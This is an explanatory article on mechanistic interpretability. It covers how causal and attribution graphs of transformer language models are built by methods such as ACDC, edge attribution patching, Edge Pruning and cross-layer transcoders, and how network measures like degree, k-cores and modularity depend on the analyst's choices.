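# Attribution graphs and causal circuit graphs as inputs to network analysis

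## What is a causal graph of a language model?

A causal graph of a language model is a directed graph whose nodes are parts of the model and whose edges are measured or estimated effects of one part on another. Such graphs come from mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines this field as the study of a neural network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers in the field usually look for a circuit, a small subgraph that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Newer work applies network analysis, which neuroscientists and others use to describe large networks, to the whole graph. This analysis can show which nodes have the most connections, whether those nodes connect to one another, and how strongly the graph divides into separate groups.

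### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons. At the end, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

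*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic action of an attention head as moving information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer works within a single position. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), it combines and refines the information that attention heads have moved there.

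Each of these components adds its output to a running total at its token position, called the residual stream, and every later component takes its input from that total. A head in layer 1 can directly affect a head in layer 20 because its output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can split any component's input into the contributions of earlier components and use those contributions to define edges. Effects run only from earlier layers to later ones, and never from a later token to an earlier one, so the graph has no loops.

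Researchers differ on what to count as a node. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) treats the state of the residual stream at each position as a node, and attention heads and MLP layers as edges. The paper counts 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges for a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, run on 100 tokens. Almost all of the edges belong to attention heads, since every head can link a token to each token before it. Other researchers use the heads and MLP layers themselves as nodes (a component graph), or replace the MLP layers with learned features and use those as nodes (an attribution graph). An attention head can be a hub in a component graph but not in the graph of Kervadec and colleagues, where it is a set of edges.

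### Weights, correlations and effects

Neuroscientists distinguish between structural, functional and effective connectivity. Structural connections are anatomical links, usually tracts of nerve fibre; functional connections are correlations in activity; and effective connections are causal influences of one region on another (Rubinov and Sporns, 2010, *Complex network measures of brain connectivity*). *A Path Already Walked*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, applies this distinction to transformers. It bases structural connectivity on the model's weights, functional connectivity on correlated activations, and effective connectivity on interventions such as patching, in which a researcher overwrites one part's activation and records what changes.

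A graph from weights needs no input text at all. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every pair of components in seven models by how well the directions in which the earlier one adds to the residual stream match the directions from which the later one takes its input. The score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where W is the earlier component's output matrix, R is the later component's input matrix and the bars denote the overall size of a matrix. C runs from 0 to 1, and for randomly oriented components the average of C² is one divided by the length of the residual vector. GPT-2 small alone has about 630 million candidate pairs. Wang grouped its heads into communities from these scores, and switching off one community destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy a pattern from earlier in the text. So the weights do carry information about function. They chart only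 the channels a model could use, however, and a given prompt may leave most of them idle.

To build a graph from correlations, a researcher runs the model on many texts and links the parts that are active together. Wang cites work by Xu (2026) that sorts attention heads into communities this way. But such a graph will also link two heads that respond to the same earlier head, even if neither affects the other.

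A causal graph is meant to record how one part of a model affects another when the model runs. The three graphs constrain each other loosely. For brains, *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* states that anatomical connectivity limits effective connectivity without determining it. The same holds for a transformer, where a strong channel in the weights has no effect when the prompt puts nothing into it.

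### What an edge stands for

An edge in a causal graph can represent either a direct effect or a total effect, depending on the researcher's definition. Suppose that part X raises part Z by 3 units. X also raises part Y by 2, and each unit of Y lowers Z by 1. The direct effect of X on Z is +3. The total effect is +1, because the route through Y contributes −2. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced attribution graphs, uses direct effects as edges and represents indirect effects as paths of several steps. Changing X and measuring the change in Z, without holding Y fixed, gives the total effect.

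In the example, the two routes partly cancel when signs are kept. Adding their absolute values gives 5, which is a fair measure of how much influence passes between X and Z but doesn't reliably show what would happen if X were absent. Many network measures accept only positive weights, and Rubinov and Sporns wrote in 2010 that analysts had to delete negative links before starting. By 2018, some measures had versions for signed networks (Sporns, *Graph theory methods*), but an analyst still has to choose between using them, taking absolute values, and splitting the graph into a positive and a negative one.

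Most causal graphs describe a single prompt, or a set of similar prompts that pose one task, because the text determines which tokens an attention head draws on and which neurons or features are active. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed connection weight, so a feature that is inactive on a prompt has no edges in that prompt's graph. They also studied the connection weights alone, across all prompts at once, but found the result often harder to interpret because many of the weights link unrelated features.

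### The network measures, on a small drawing

An example graph has eight nodes, A to H, and every arrow runs from an earlier letter to a later one. A, B, C and D all connect to one another. C and D each send an arrow to E. E sends one arrow to F, and F, G and H all connect to one another. All 12 arrows have weight 1 except the one from E to F, which has weight 6.

| Measure | Meaning | In the drawing |
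|---|---|---|
| Degree | Number of edges at a node, incoming and outgoing | C and D have 4, E has 3, H has 2 |
| Strength | Sum of the weights of those edges | E and F have 8, C and D have 4 |
| Density | Share of possible edges that are present | 12 of 28, or 0.43 |
| Path length | Number of edges on the shortest route from one node to another | 4 from A to H |
| Betweenness | How many shortest routes between other nodes pass through a node (often given as a share) | 12 for E, 10 for F, 4 each for C and D |
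| k-core | What is left after removing nodes with fewer than k edges, again and again, until none remain | The 3-core is A, B, C and D |
| Rich club | High-degree nodes with more edges among themselves than chance would give | The six nodes with 3 or more edges share 9 of 15 possible |
| Modularity | How far edges fall inside groups, beyond what the nodes' degrees alone would produce | 0.33 for the groups A–E and F–H |
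| Hub | A node that scores unusually high on a stated measure | C and D by degree, E by betweenness |

To find the 3-core, we first remove G and H, which have two edges each. That leaves F with one edge, so we remove it too. E then has only its edges from C and D, so we also remove E. The four remaining nodes have three edges each and form the 3-core.

Even for a graph this small, the measurements depend on some choices. The density of 0.43 assumes that arrows can only run forwards, as in a transformer. If backward arrows were also counted as possible, the density would be 0.21. The modularity figure ignores the direction of the arrows, and moving E into the group with F, G and H lowers it only from 0.33 to 0.32, so one grouping is barely better than the other. Sporns warns that large networks often have many such near-equal groupings, and advises combining them instead of picking one. The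 9 edges out of 15 are not evidence of a rich club until they are compared with the number in similar random graphs (a null model).

E is the bigger problem. Every route from the first four nodes to the last three passes through it, yet its degree is exactly average and the k-core procedure removes it. In *Knotty-Centrality*, Shanahan and Wildie (2012) found the same mismatch between centrality and degree in a real network, the power grid of the western United States. Their measure combines betweenness with dense interconnection. The four nodes in the cluster it ranked most central had between 4 and 7 connections each, while the maximum in the network was 19, and none of the four belonged to the rich club.

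In brains the measures agree better. *Mapping the Structural Core of Human Cerebral Cortex* (Hagmann, Cammoun and colleagues, 2008) identified a core of regions that are all high in degree, strength and betweenness. *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex* reports a correlation of 0.556 between a node's depth in the k-core ordering and its depth in the rich club, so the two overlap clearly but are far from identical. There is no particular reason to expect a language model to resemble a brain in this respect, so a claim that it has "hubs" or "a core" means little without a specified measure.

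### Why anyone measures this

The main reason is to test whether a model routes information through a few highly connected parts. Shanahan and Wildie wanted their measure for a similar hypothesis about brains, which is that signals compete in a connective core and the winners reach everything else from there. This is close to Global Workspace Theory, a leading theory of consciousness, on which information becomes conscious when it is broadcast to many specialised processes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a result by Gurnee and colleagues that gives a reason to look for such parts in language models. They identified a limited set of internal representations, mostly in the middle layers, whose content is available throughout the model within a single pass. If that is right, we might expect a causal graph to show some sort of hub or core in those layers.

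Kervadec and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence for concentration. In ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. In one of those models, 20% of the components accounted for 80% of the edges in these subgraphs across the dataset. They call such a subgraph a "minimal core", but it is not a core in the sense of the k-core or the rich club, because they selected it for being small and sufficient, and its nodes need not be densely connected.

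A node's position in the graph also does not show what the node does. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) examined models built with an explicit workspace through which their modules communicate. Two models differed only in their training data, yet one used the workspace to forward answers worked out elsewhere, while in the other the receiving module combined the message with its own knowledge. A node that many paths pass through could therefore be forwarding a finished answer or supplying information that a later component combines with its own.

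### The analyst's part in the graph

A problem for all of these interpretations is that the analyst helps make the graph being measured. *A Path Already Walked*, which reports no experiments of its own, argues that a transformer gives rise to many possible graphs. It asks researchers to state what the nodes are, how they handled signs and directions, which prompts they used, where they set the threshold for keeping an edge, and which random graphs serve as the baseline. Without these details, the paper warns, claims about rich clubs or modularity "mainly report preprocessing choices". Rubinov and Sporns had earlier raised the problem in brain research, noting that thresholds are often arbitrary and recommending that the analysis be repeated over a wide range of them.

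The eight-node drawing shows how large the effect can be. If we drop every edge with a weight below 2, only the arrow from E to F remains. The 3-core of A, B, C and D disappears because all its edges were weak. If we instead keep all the edges but record total effects rather than direct ones, each node has an arrow to every node after it, unless positive and negative routes cancel exactly. The density rises from 0.43 to 1 and the betweenness of E falls from 12 to 0, although the underlying system has not changed.

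## How do circuit-discovery methods choose edges?

Automated circuit-discovery methods score each edge, or connection between two components, by how much the model's output changes when that edge carries information from a different prompt. They keep the highest-scoring edges, which form a component graph. The methods differ in whether they measure or estimate the effects, and in how they decide which edges to keep.

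### Patching a node and patching an edge

Circuit-discovery methods build on activation patching, which needs a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt and a metric. In indirect object identification (IOI), a common test case, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to", and the right continuation is "Mary". In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) make the corrupted prompt by replacing the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Their metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.80 on the clean prompts and 0.03 on the corrupted ones.

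To patch a node, a researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves every component's output. The researcher then runs the clean prompt and replaces one head's output with its saved output from the corrupted run. If the logit difference falls from 3.8 to 2.8, patching that head has an effect of about 1.0 on this pair of prompts.

Patching an edge is more selective. The researcher swaps one sender's contribution to the input of one receiver, while all other components still get the clean version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect of the edge from i to j as

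s = M(clean run) − M(clean run with the edge i → j corrupted),

where M is the metric. A positive s means that the edge supports the behaviour, and a negative s means that it works against it. Note that s is a change in the model's final output, not in the receiver j, so it differs from the direct effects that Ameisen and colleagues use as edges.

The choice of corrupted prompt partly determines what the graph describes. As Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a corrupted IOI prompt with a random name turns the task into choosing the right name over a random one. Researchers can avoid corrupted prompts by overwriting activations with zeros or averages, but zeros may put the model into states it never reaches in normal use. A newer method, from *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), drops the contrast entirely and looks for directions that the gradients of many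 paraphrases share. On twelve tasks, it matched or beat the patching-based estimates described below. However, it ranks components without scoring the edges between them, so a network analyst can't use it alone.

### ACDC: testing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the long series of patching experiments that researchers had been running by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), usually takes KL divergence as its metric. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. Here it compares the next-token predictions of the full model with those of the pruned one. The algorithm runs as follows:

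1. Start with the full graph and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. Take the first node and one of its incoming edges. Corrupt that edge, along with every edge removed so far, and compute the average KL divergence over the prompts.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

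By the time ACDC reaches a node, it has already decided which of the node's outgoing edges to keep. If it kept none, the node's incoming edges cannot affect the output, so ACDC removes them too.

ACDC tests each edge in a partly pruned model, so the order of testing can matter. Suppose two heads send the same information to a third head, and either one is enough. Removing the first edge barely changes the model's output, so ACDC removes it. Removing the second would now change the output a lot, so that edge stays. The resulting graph shows only one of the two contributing heads. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order changed their results.

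On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On IOI, with τ at 0.0575, it recovered nine heads, all of which belonged to a 26-head circuit previously found by hand. It missed the "negative" heads, which lower the score of the right answer. With τ at 0.00398, it kept 443 edges and found negative heads, but it also included several heads that the earlier researchers had not listed.

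ACDC was also sensitive to the choice of metric. Conmy and colleagues scored its agreement with the hand-found circuits on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the year task, ACDC scored 0.853 with KL divergence but only 0.461 with the difference in probability between right and wrong years.

ACDC's other limitation is the compute it needs. It needs a new run of the model for each edge it tests, and larger models have far more edges.

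### EAP: estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the experiments with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). Let L be the loss, defined as the metric with its sign reversed, so that a rise in L is a fall in the logit difference. Let z be the sender's output on the clean prompt and z′ its output on the corrupted one. If we treat L as a function of what the edge carries, a first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

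L(z′) ≈ L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(z).

The estimated effect of corrupting the edge is therefore (z′ − z) · ∇L(z). Because the receiver's input is a sum, a small change in one sender's term has the same effect as an equal change in the whole input. So ∇L(z) is just the gradient at the receiver's input, and it's the same vector for every sender. This gives the EAP score:

score = (change in the sender's output) · (gradient at the receiver's input).

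One run on the corrupted prompt gives every z′, one run on the clean prompt gives every z, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Scoring each edge then takes one dot product.

In a toy model whose vectors have two entries instead of 768, an edge's sender outputs (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 2) on the corrupted one, a change of (−2, 1). The gradient of the loss at the receiver is (−0.4, 0.3), so the edge's score is (−2)(−0.4) + (1)(0.3) = 1.1. EAP thus estimates that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 1.1, for example from 3.8 to 2.7.

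Now suppose that actually patching the edge lowers it by only 0.8. The estimate is wrong because the gradient gives the slope at the clean value, and the slope changes on the way to the corrupted value. Syed and colleagues found large errors of this kind in a small model that completes Python documentation. The exact effects and the EAP scores had an R² of only 0.27, and EAP overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. Even so, EAP agreed with the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes this to circuit discovery depending more on ranking the edges correctly than on estimating the sizes of their effects accurately.

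That defence doesn't help a network analyst who wants to use the scores as edge weights, because node strength and other weighted measures depend on the sizes of the scores, which EAP estimates poorly.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component. The leading error term is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H holds the second derivatives of the metric. The downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own and almost uncorrelated with it, so you can't tell which estimates are bad by looking at the component alone. They therefore compute the term for the whole network and divide its size by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. In the toy example, if the second-order term accounts for the whole error of 0.3, the score is 0.3/1.1, or about 0.27. A score near 1 means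 the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the correction in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang patched whole components, not edges, but EAP relies on the same expansion.

### Why KL divergence breaks EAP, and how EAP-IG helps

EAP can't use KL divergence, the metric that Conmy and colleagues recommend. EAP takes its gradient on the clean prompt before any patching, when the model under test and the reference model are the same and their KL divergence is zero. KL divergence is never negative, so this is its minimum, and its gradient there is zero. Every edge therefore gets a score of zero, however important it is. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

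A milder version of the problem can occur with any metric. If the loss is nearly flat at the clean value but steep farther from it, EAP will give an important edge a low score.

Hanna and colleagues dealt with both problems by borrowing integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which inputs matter to a model. Their method, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at several blends of the two prompts and averages the results:

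score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(blend k), for k = 1 to m.

Blend k lies k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The method blends the token vectors because the sentences themselves can't be blended. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. Suppose the five gradients in the toy example, each multiplied by the change in the sender, give 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Their average is 0.9, which is closer to the measured 0.8 than EAP's 1.1. With KL divergence, the fifth term is still zero because the fifth blend is the clean prompt, but the other four generally aren't.

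Hanna and colleagues compared the methods' faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They corrupted every edge outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained, on a scale from 0 (its performance on corrupted prompts) to 1 (the full model's performance). On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP layer too low. On a task that asks for a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while EAP was only about halfway there. On IOI with the logit difference as the metric, exact patching did better than both, soon passing 0.8 while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6.

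Somewhat surprisingly, EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the exact patching effects with less error than EAP, although its scores correlated better with them (above 0.8 on every task). This may be partly because EAP-IG blends the whole prompt, so its gradients come from a model in which everything has shifted, whereas exact patching changes a single edge.

The same paper also gave evidence against the earlier practice of judging methods by their agreement with hand-found circuits. The smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%.

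### Threshold, top k or learned masks

Once the edges have scores, a researcher still has to decide which to keep.

| Rule | What the researcher sets | Number of edges | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect threshold | The smallest effect worth keeping | Comes out of the run | ACDC |
| Top k | The number of edges, k | Fixed in advance, before any clean-up | EAP, EAP-IG |
| Learned masks | A target share of edges to remove | Close to the target | Edge Pruning, the hybrid method |

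Hanna and colleagues use a variant of the top-k rule that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Taking the highest-scoring edges overall often leaves nodes with no route from the input or to the output, and removing these dead ends shrinks the circuit. One EAP circuit went from 1,000 edges to 807. The variant guarantees that every node has a route to the output, but some may still have no route from the input, so Hanna and colleagues also remove dead ends afterwards.

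Both ACDC's threshold and the top-k rule have trouble with edges that matter only in combination. EAP scores each edge as if all the others were intact. ACDC accounts for the edges it has already removed but never reconsiders them. Learned masks avoid this problem by adjusting all the edges together. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, Edge Pruning. Each edge has a mask, a number between 0 and 1. The receiver gets a mixture of the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, and the mask sets the clean share. Training adjusts the masks but not the model's weights, to keep the KL divergence low while moving the share of removed edges towards a target. After training, masks above a cut-off become 1 and the rest become 0. A binary search picks the cut-off so that the share of edges kept equals the average mask value.

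Edge Pruning also learns one mask per node, which can remove all of that node's outgoing edges at once. Bhaskar and colleagues added these node masks because edge masks alone had difficulty reaching high sparsity. They could complicate network analysis, because removing edges a node at a time could concentrate the remaining edges on fewer sending nodes and make hubs look more pronounced.

Their comparison on IOI, again with GPT-2 small, removed about 96.6% of the edges with each method. Lower KL divergence is better.

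| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | Not run | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

In a separate comparison, Edge Pruning found a circuit as faithful as an ACDC circuit but with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model with 3.87 million edges, where it found two circuits for evaluating logical expressions. The circuit for prompts with an instruction had 1,041 edges, and the circuit for prompts with worked examples had 1,464. The worked-examples circuit reached 87.25% accuracy, compared with 89.25% for the full model. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 high-end GPUs.

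Repeating the training can produce a different circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks on GPT-2 small from 12 random starting points for each of three tasks. The circuits were about equally sparse and faithful, but any two typically shared only 50–70% of the edges that appeared in either. An analyst who uses a single run is therefore measuring only one of several similarly good graphs.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to combine the speed of EAP with the faithfulness of learned masks. The method first runs EAP with a generous cut-off to discard the clearly unimportant edges, then uses the EAP scores as starting values for Edge Pruning. With 94% of edges removed on IOI, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. The KL divergence was practically the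 same (0.188 and 0.190), and the hybrid's logit difference was slightly lower (3.42 and 3.48). EAP alone took 4 seconds and reached a logit difference of 3.13, but it dropped some of the "S-inhibition" heads, which stop other heads from copying the wrong name. These heads have low individual scores even though the task depends on them, and the hybrid kept all four that Gu and colleagues list. They tested only one task on one small model, so it's unclear how far the gains extend.

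### The 2025 benchmark

Most comparisons from 2023 and 2024 used GPT-2 small, and each paper used its own metric. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, is a better guide. It covers four models of up to 8 billion parameters and scores each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. The main score is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better.

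On IOI in GPT-2 small, exact edge patching scored 0.02 (lower is better), while EAP, EAP-IG and a learned-mask method all scored 0.03. Random circuits scored 0.75. The methods therefore barely differ on GPT-2 small, the main model in early comparisons. The spread was much wider in Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), from 0.02 for EAP-IG and 0.03 for learned masks to 0.15 for EAP and 0.49 for exact patching. EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark, though EAP slightly beat it on the harder science questions in Llama-3.1 8B (0.18 against 0.22).

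Exact measurements of an edge's effect can do worse than estimates of it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on too few examples. They add that even the exact effect of removing one edge may be a poor guide to the effect of removing thousands together. If so, better estimates of single-edge effects will improve circuits only up to a point.

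Later work uses the same benchmark but computes the scores differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient in EAP and EAP-IG with a modified one, called RelP, and reports that it works well for edges between large components. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) obtains its attribution scores by training.

### What a network analyst receives

A component graph of GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: the input, 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and the output. The number of possible edges depends on the counting method. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine which tokens the head draws on, and the value determines what it copies from them. Hanna and colleagues count edges into each input separately, which gives 32,491 possible edges. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923, which is 432 more, or three extra edges for each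 head, presumably its internal links. Counting each connected pair of nodes only once gives 11,611.

This affects even density, the simplest measure. A circuit of 1,000 edges has a density of 3.1% when the full graph has 32,491 edges. Most network software is designed for at most one edge between two nodes, so an analyst will probably merge the parallel query, key and value edges. Merging reduces the full graph to 11,611 edges and leaves between 334 and 1,000 in the circuit, depending on how many were parallel. The density is then between 2.9% and 8.6%.

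EAP and EAP-IG score every possible edge, so before any edges are removed, the graph links every pair of nodes except heads in the same layer. Counting each pair once, every head has 146 neighbours and every MLP layer has 157, so the MLP layers would rank as the top hubs by degree in any GPT-2 small graph, whatever the prompt. Degree only becomes informative after some edges are removed, so it depends partly on the rule used to select them.

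The top-k rule sets the number of edges in advance. Circuits for two tasks with k = 500 therefore have the same density, apart from differences due to dead ends, and this isn't evidence that the model uses equally dense circuits for both. Similarly, the procedure guarantees that a circuit grown backwards from the output is in one piece. An effect threshold lets the edge count vary between tasks, but the count then depends on the threshold and on the units of the metric.

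The scores themselves have several properties that matter for weighted measures:

- **They have signs.** Selection normally uses absolute values, so that edges that work against the behaviour also stay in.
- **They all measure effects on the final output.** If the edge from A to B and the edge from B to C both score 0.5, this may be the same half-unit of effect counted twice along one route. Multiplying or adding scores along a path has no clear meaning.
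- **Signed outgoing strength is not new information.** In EAP, the signed scores on a node's outgoing edges add up to the score that the same method gives the node as a whole, because the gradients at the receivers sum to the gradient at the sender's output. Ranking nodes this way repeats a ranking of their individual importance.
- **Only the EAP family gives comparable weights.** ACDC measures each edge in a differently pruned model, and Edge Pruning ends with edges that are simply present or absent.

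Finally, these graphs usually combine token positions and prompts. A node normally stands for a head at all positions, so its scores are sums over the text. Conmy and colleagues mention a head that does two different jobs at two positions in the Python documentation task, which their graph doesn't separate. Such a head could look like a hub only because its two roles are combined. Researchers also average the scores over a batch of prompt pairs. If they average before taking absolute values, an edge that scores +1 on half the pairs and −1 on the other half averages to 0 and disappears. The usual component graph therefore describes a task rather than a single prompt, although researchers can score a single pair, and EAP circuits can vary considerably when the prompts change.

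## How is an attribution graph built?

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt, and its nodes are much smaller than the attention heads and MLP layers of a component graph. To build one, researchers first train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using units that are easier to interpret. They then run the model on a prompt and calculate how strongly each active unit contributes to each later one. The edges therefore describe an imitation of the model, so a network analyst needs to know how accurate it is.

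### Features in place of MLP layers

Many neurons in an MLP layer seem to respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor nodes for the graph. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons. To undo this, researchers use transcoders, which take the same input as an MLP layer and learn to predict its output. A transcoder has many more units than the layer, but a training penalty keeps all but a few of them at zero on any token. These units are called features, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital".

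Each feature has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a direction in the residual stream, and its dot product with the stream's current vector is the feature's pre-activation. The feature's activation equals the pre-activation if that exceeds a learned threshold, and is zero otherwise. The decoder is a vector that is multiplied by the activation and added to the predicted MLP output.

A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP layer, so a researcher trains one for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but has a separate decoder for that layer and for every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

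ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), for ℓ′ = 1 to ℓ,

where a(ℓ′) holds the activations of the features that take their input at layer ℓ′, and W(ℓ′→ℓ) holds their decoders for layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus the penalty on active features.

"Circuit Tracing" describes cross-layer transcoders trained for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A transcoder for Haiku with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, had an error of 21.7%.

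### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP layer's output and keeps the original attention heads. On test prompts chosen to exclude easy tokens, the research model's replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original half the time. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 59% token accuracy for GPT-2 small with about 590,000 features. Errors in early layers feed into later ones and build up, so even with a good transcoder the replacement model can give a different answer from the original.

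Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back whatever the features did not reconstruct. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original model's run. A head's attention pattern is how much it draws on each earlier token, and the normalisation denominators are the numbers the model uses to rescale the residual stream before it enters a component.

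The local replacement model now has exactly the same output as the original on that one prompt. This is not evidence that the features are good, because the corrections would make the outputs match however poor the features were. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere.

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the edges easy to define. The features' thresholds are then the only nonlinear steps left, so everything between one feature's decoder and the next feature's encoder is multiplication and addition.

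### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

| Node | What it represents | Sends edges | Receives edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | The starting vector of one token in the prompt | Yes | No |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error node | The part of an MLP layer's output at one position that the features missed | Yes | No |
| Output | The logit of one candidate next token | No | Yes |

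A feature that is active at three positions gives three nodes. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between them. The virtual weight adds up every linear route from the source's decoders to the target's encoder. Some routes run straight along the residual stream. Others pass through one or more attention heads, each of which multiplies the signal by its frozen attention weight and applies a fixed transformation.

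Because all these routes are linear, a feature's pre-activation is simply the sum of its incoming edges:

h(t) = Σ A(s→t), over all sources s.

One example in Ameisen and colleagues is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output through features that promote each letter in its correct position. Suppose a "Digital" feature has activation 4 and a two-entry decoder (1, 0.5), and a "say D" feature at the last token has encoder (0.4, 0.2). The dot product of the decoder and encoder is 0.5. If one attention head carries the decoder vector to the last token, changing it only by scaling it by an attention weight of 0.6, the virtual weight is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Multiplying this by the activation gives an edge weight of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

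Suppose the other incoming edges are 0.5 from a token, −0.3 from another feature and 0.2 from an error node. The pre-activation is then 1.6, and with a threshold of 1 the "say D" feature is active at 1.6. Without the "Digital" edge of 1.2, the pre-activation would be 0.4 and the feature would switch off, so its activation would fall by 1.6 rather than 1.2. An edge weight is therefore the exact amount the source contributes to the target's input, but it only roughly predicts the effect of removing the source.

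A program computes the graph by running one backward pass for each target, which gives all of that target's incoming edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers nearly always prune the graph before looking at it.

Under these definitions, only features can have a betweenness above zero, because every other type of node is always the start or end of a path. Attention heads are not nodes, so they have no degree, even if a single head carries hundreds of edges. An edge's weight is in the units of the feature that receives it, so equal weights into different features may mean quite different things, and summing a node's raw outgoing weights mixes these units.

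### Cross-layer features shorten the paths

The choice of transcoder changes the shape of the graph. On one analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features.

Their average path length covers all routes from the tokens to the output and weights each by its strength, whereas network analysts normally use the shortest path. For example, if a direct edge carries 40% of a token's influence on the output and a three-edge route carries the other 60%, the average is 2.2 and the shortest path is 1. These graphs can contain direct edges from tokens to outputs, so the shortest path can be 1 even when most of the computation takes several steps.

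Much of the shortening comes from collapsing chains of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and each component rescales it before reading, so old information fades unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time the information is rewritten. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole chain with features in layer 1 that write to all later layers.

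This difference matters a lot for hub measures. Seven Copenhagen features, each with a moderate number of edges, can become one feature with most of the edges of all seven. For the same model and prompt, an analyst might then find a hub in one graph and none in the other.

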